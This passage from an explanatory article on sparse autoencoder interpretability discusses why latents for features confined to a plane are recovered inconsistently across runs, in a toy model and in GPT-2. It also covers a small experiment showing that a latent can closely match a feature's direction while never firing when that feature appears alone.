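Gerasimov and colleagues also built a toy model of the disagreement. It has 100 features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 have generic directions and 20 lie in a single plane. Each input contains eight features at strength 1. Across runs, the SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but not the same directions inside it each time, so latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

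Features planted in a plane are hard to recover because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The spark is therefore at most three, which guarantees a unique decomposition only when one feature is active, and about half of the inputs contain two or more of the 20 features. The inputs with only one still reveal individual directions. The researchers partly recovered the planted features by clustering examples on which one unstable latent was active, so the data contained information that the SAE did not use.

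Something similar may happen in GPT-2. The latents that rarely reappeared across runs were concentrated in a lower-dimensional region, which was similar from run to run. Removing them barely affected reconstruction and mattered less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower firing rates. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

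### Whether a matching latent does the work

Even when the list of features is correct, a latent that matches a feature's direction may not have the feature's effect. A small experiment, posted on a forum in 2026 without peer review, tested this by removing or amplifying individual latents. It used L1 and TopK SAEs, trained with three random starts per setting on a retrained version of the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues. The cosine similarity between a latent and its feature had a correlation of 0.657 with how specifically the latent affected that feature.

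In a deliberately weak SAE, 17 of 22 matched features had a latent that never fired when the feature appeared alone, compared with 2 of 22 in the best SAE tested. In the weak SAE, one of these latents had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its feature.

A composite latent could behave this way. Suppose its encoder and decoder both point along 0.92f₁ + 0.39f₂, and it fires only when its reading exceeds 1. Feature f₁ alone gives a reading of 0.92, so the latent does not fire. Both features together give 1.31, so it does. The latent would be a good match for f₁ by MCC, but its recall on inputs with f₁ alone would be zero.

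The experiment was too small to show how common this is, and it didn't involve a language model. Toy studies that report recall as well as MCC already guard against the problem. The reverse also happens in language models. For example, the "short" latent strongly affected Gemma's answer despite its low cosine with the probe for S.
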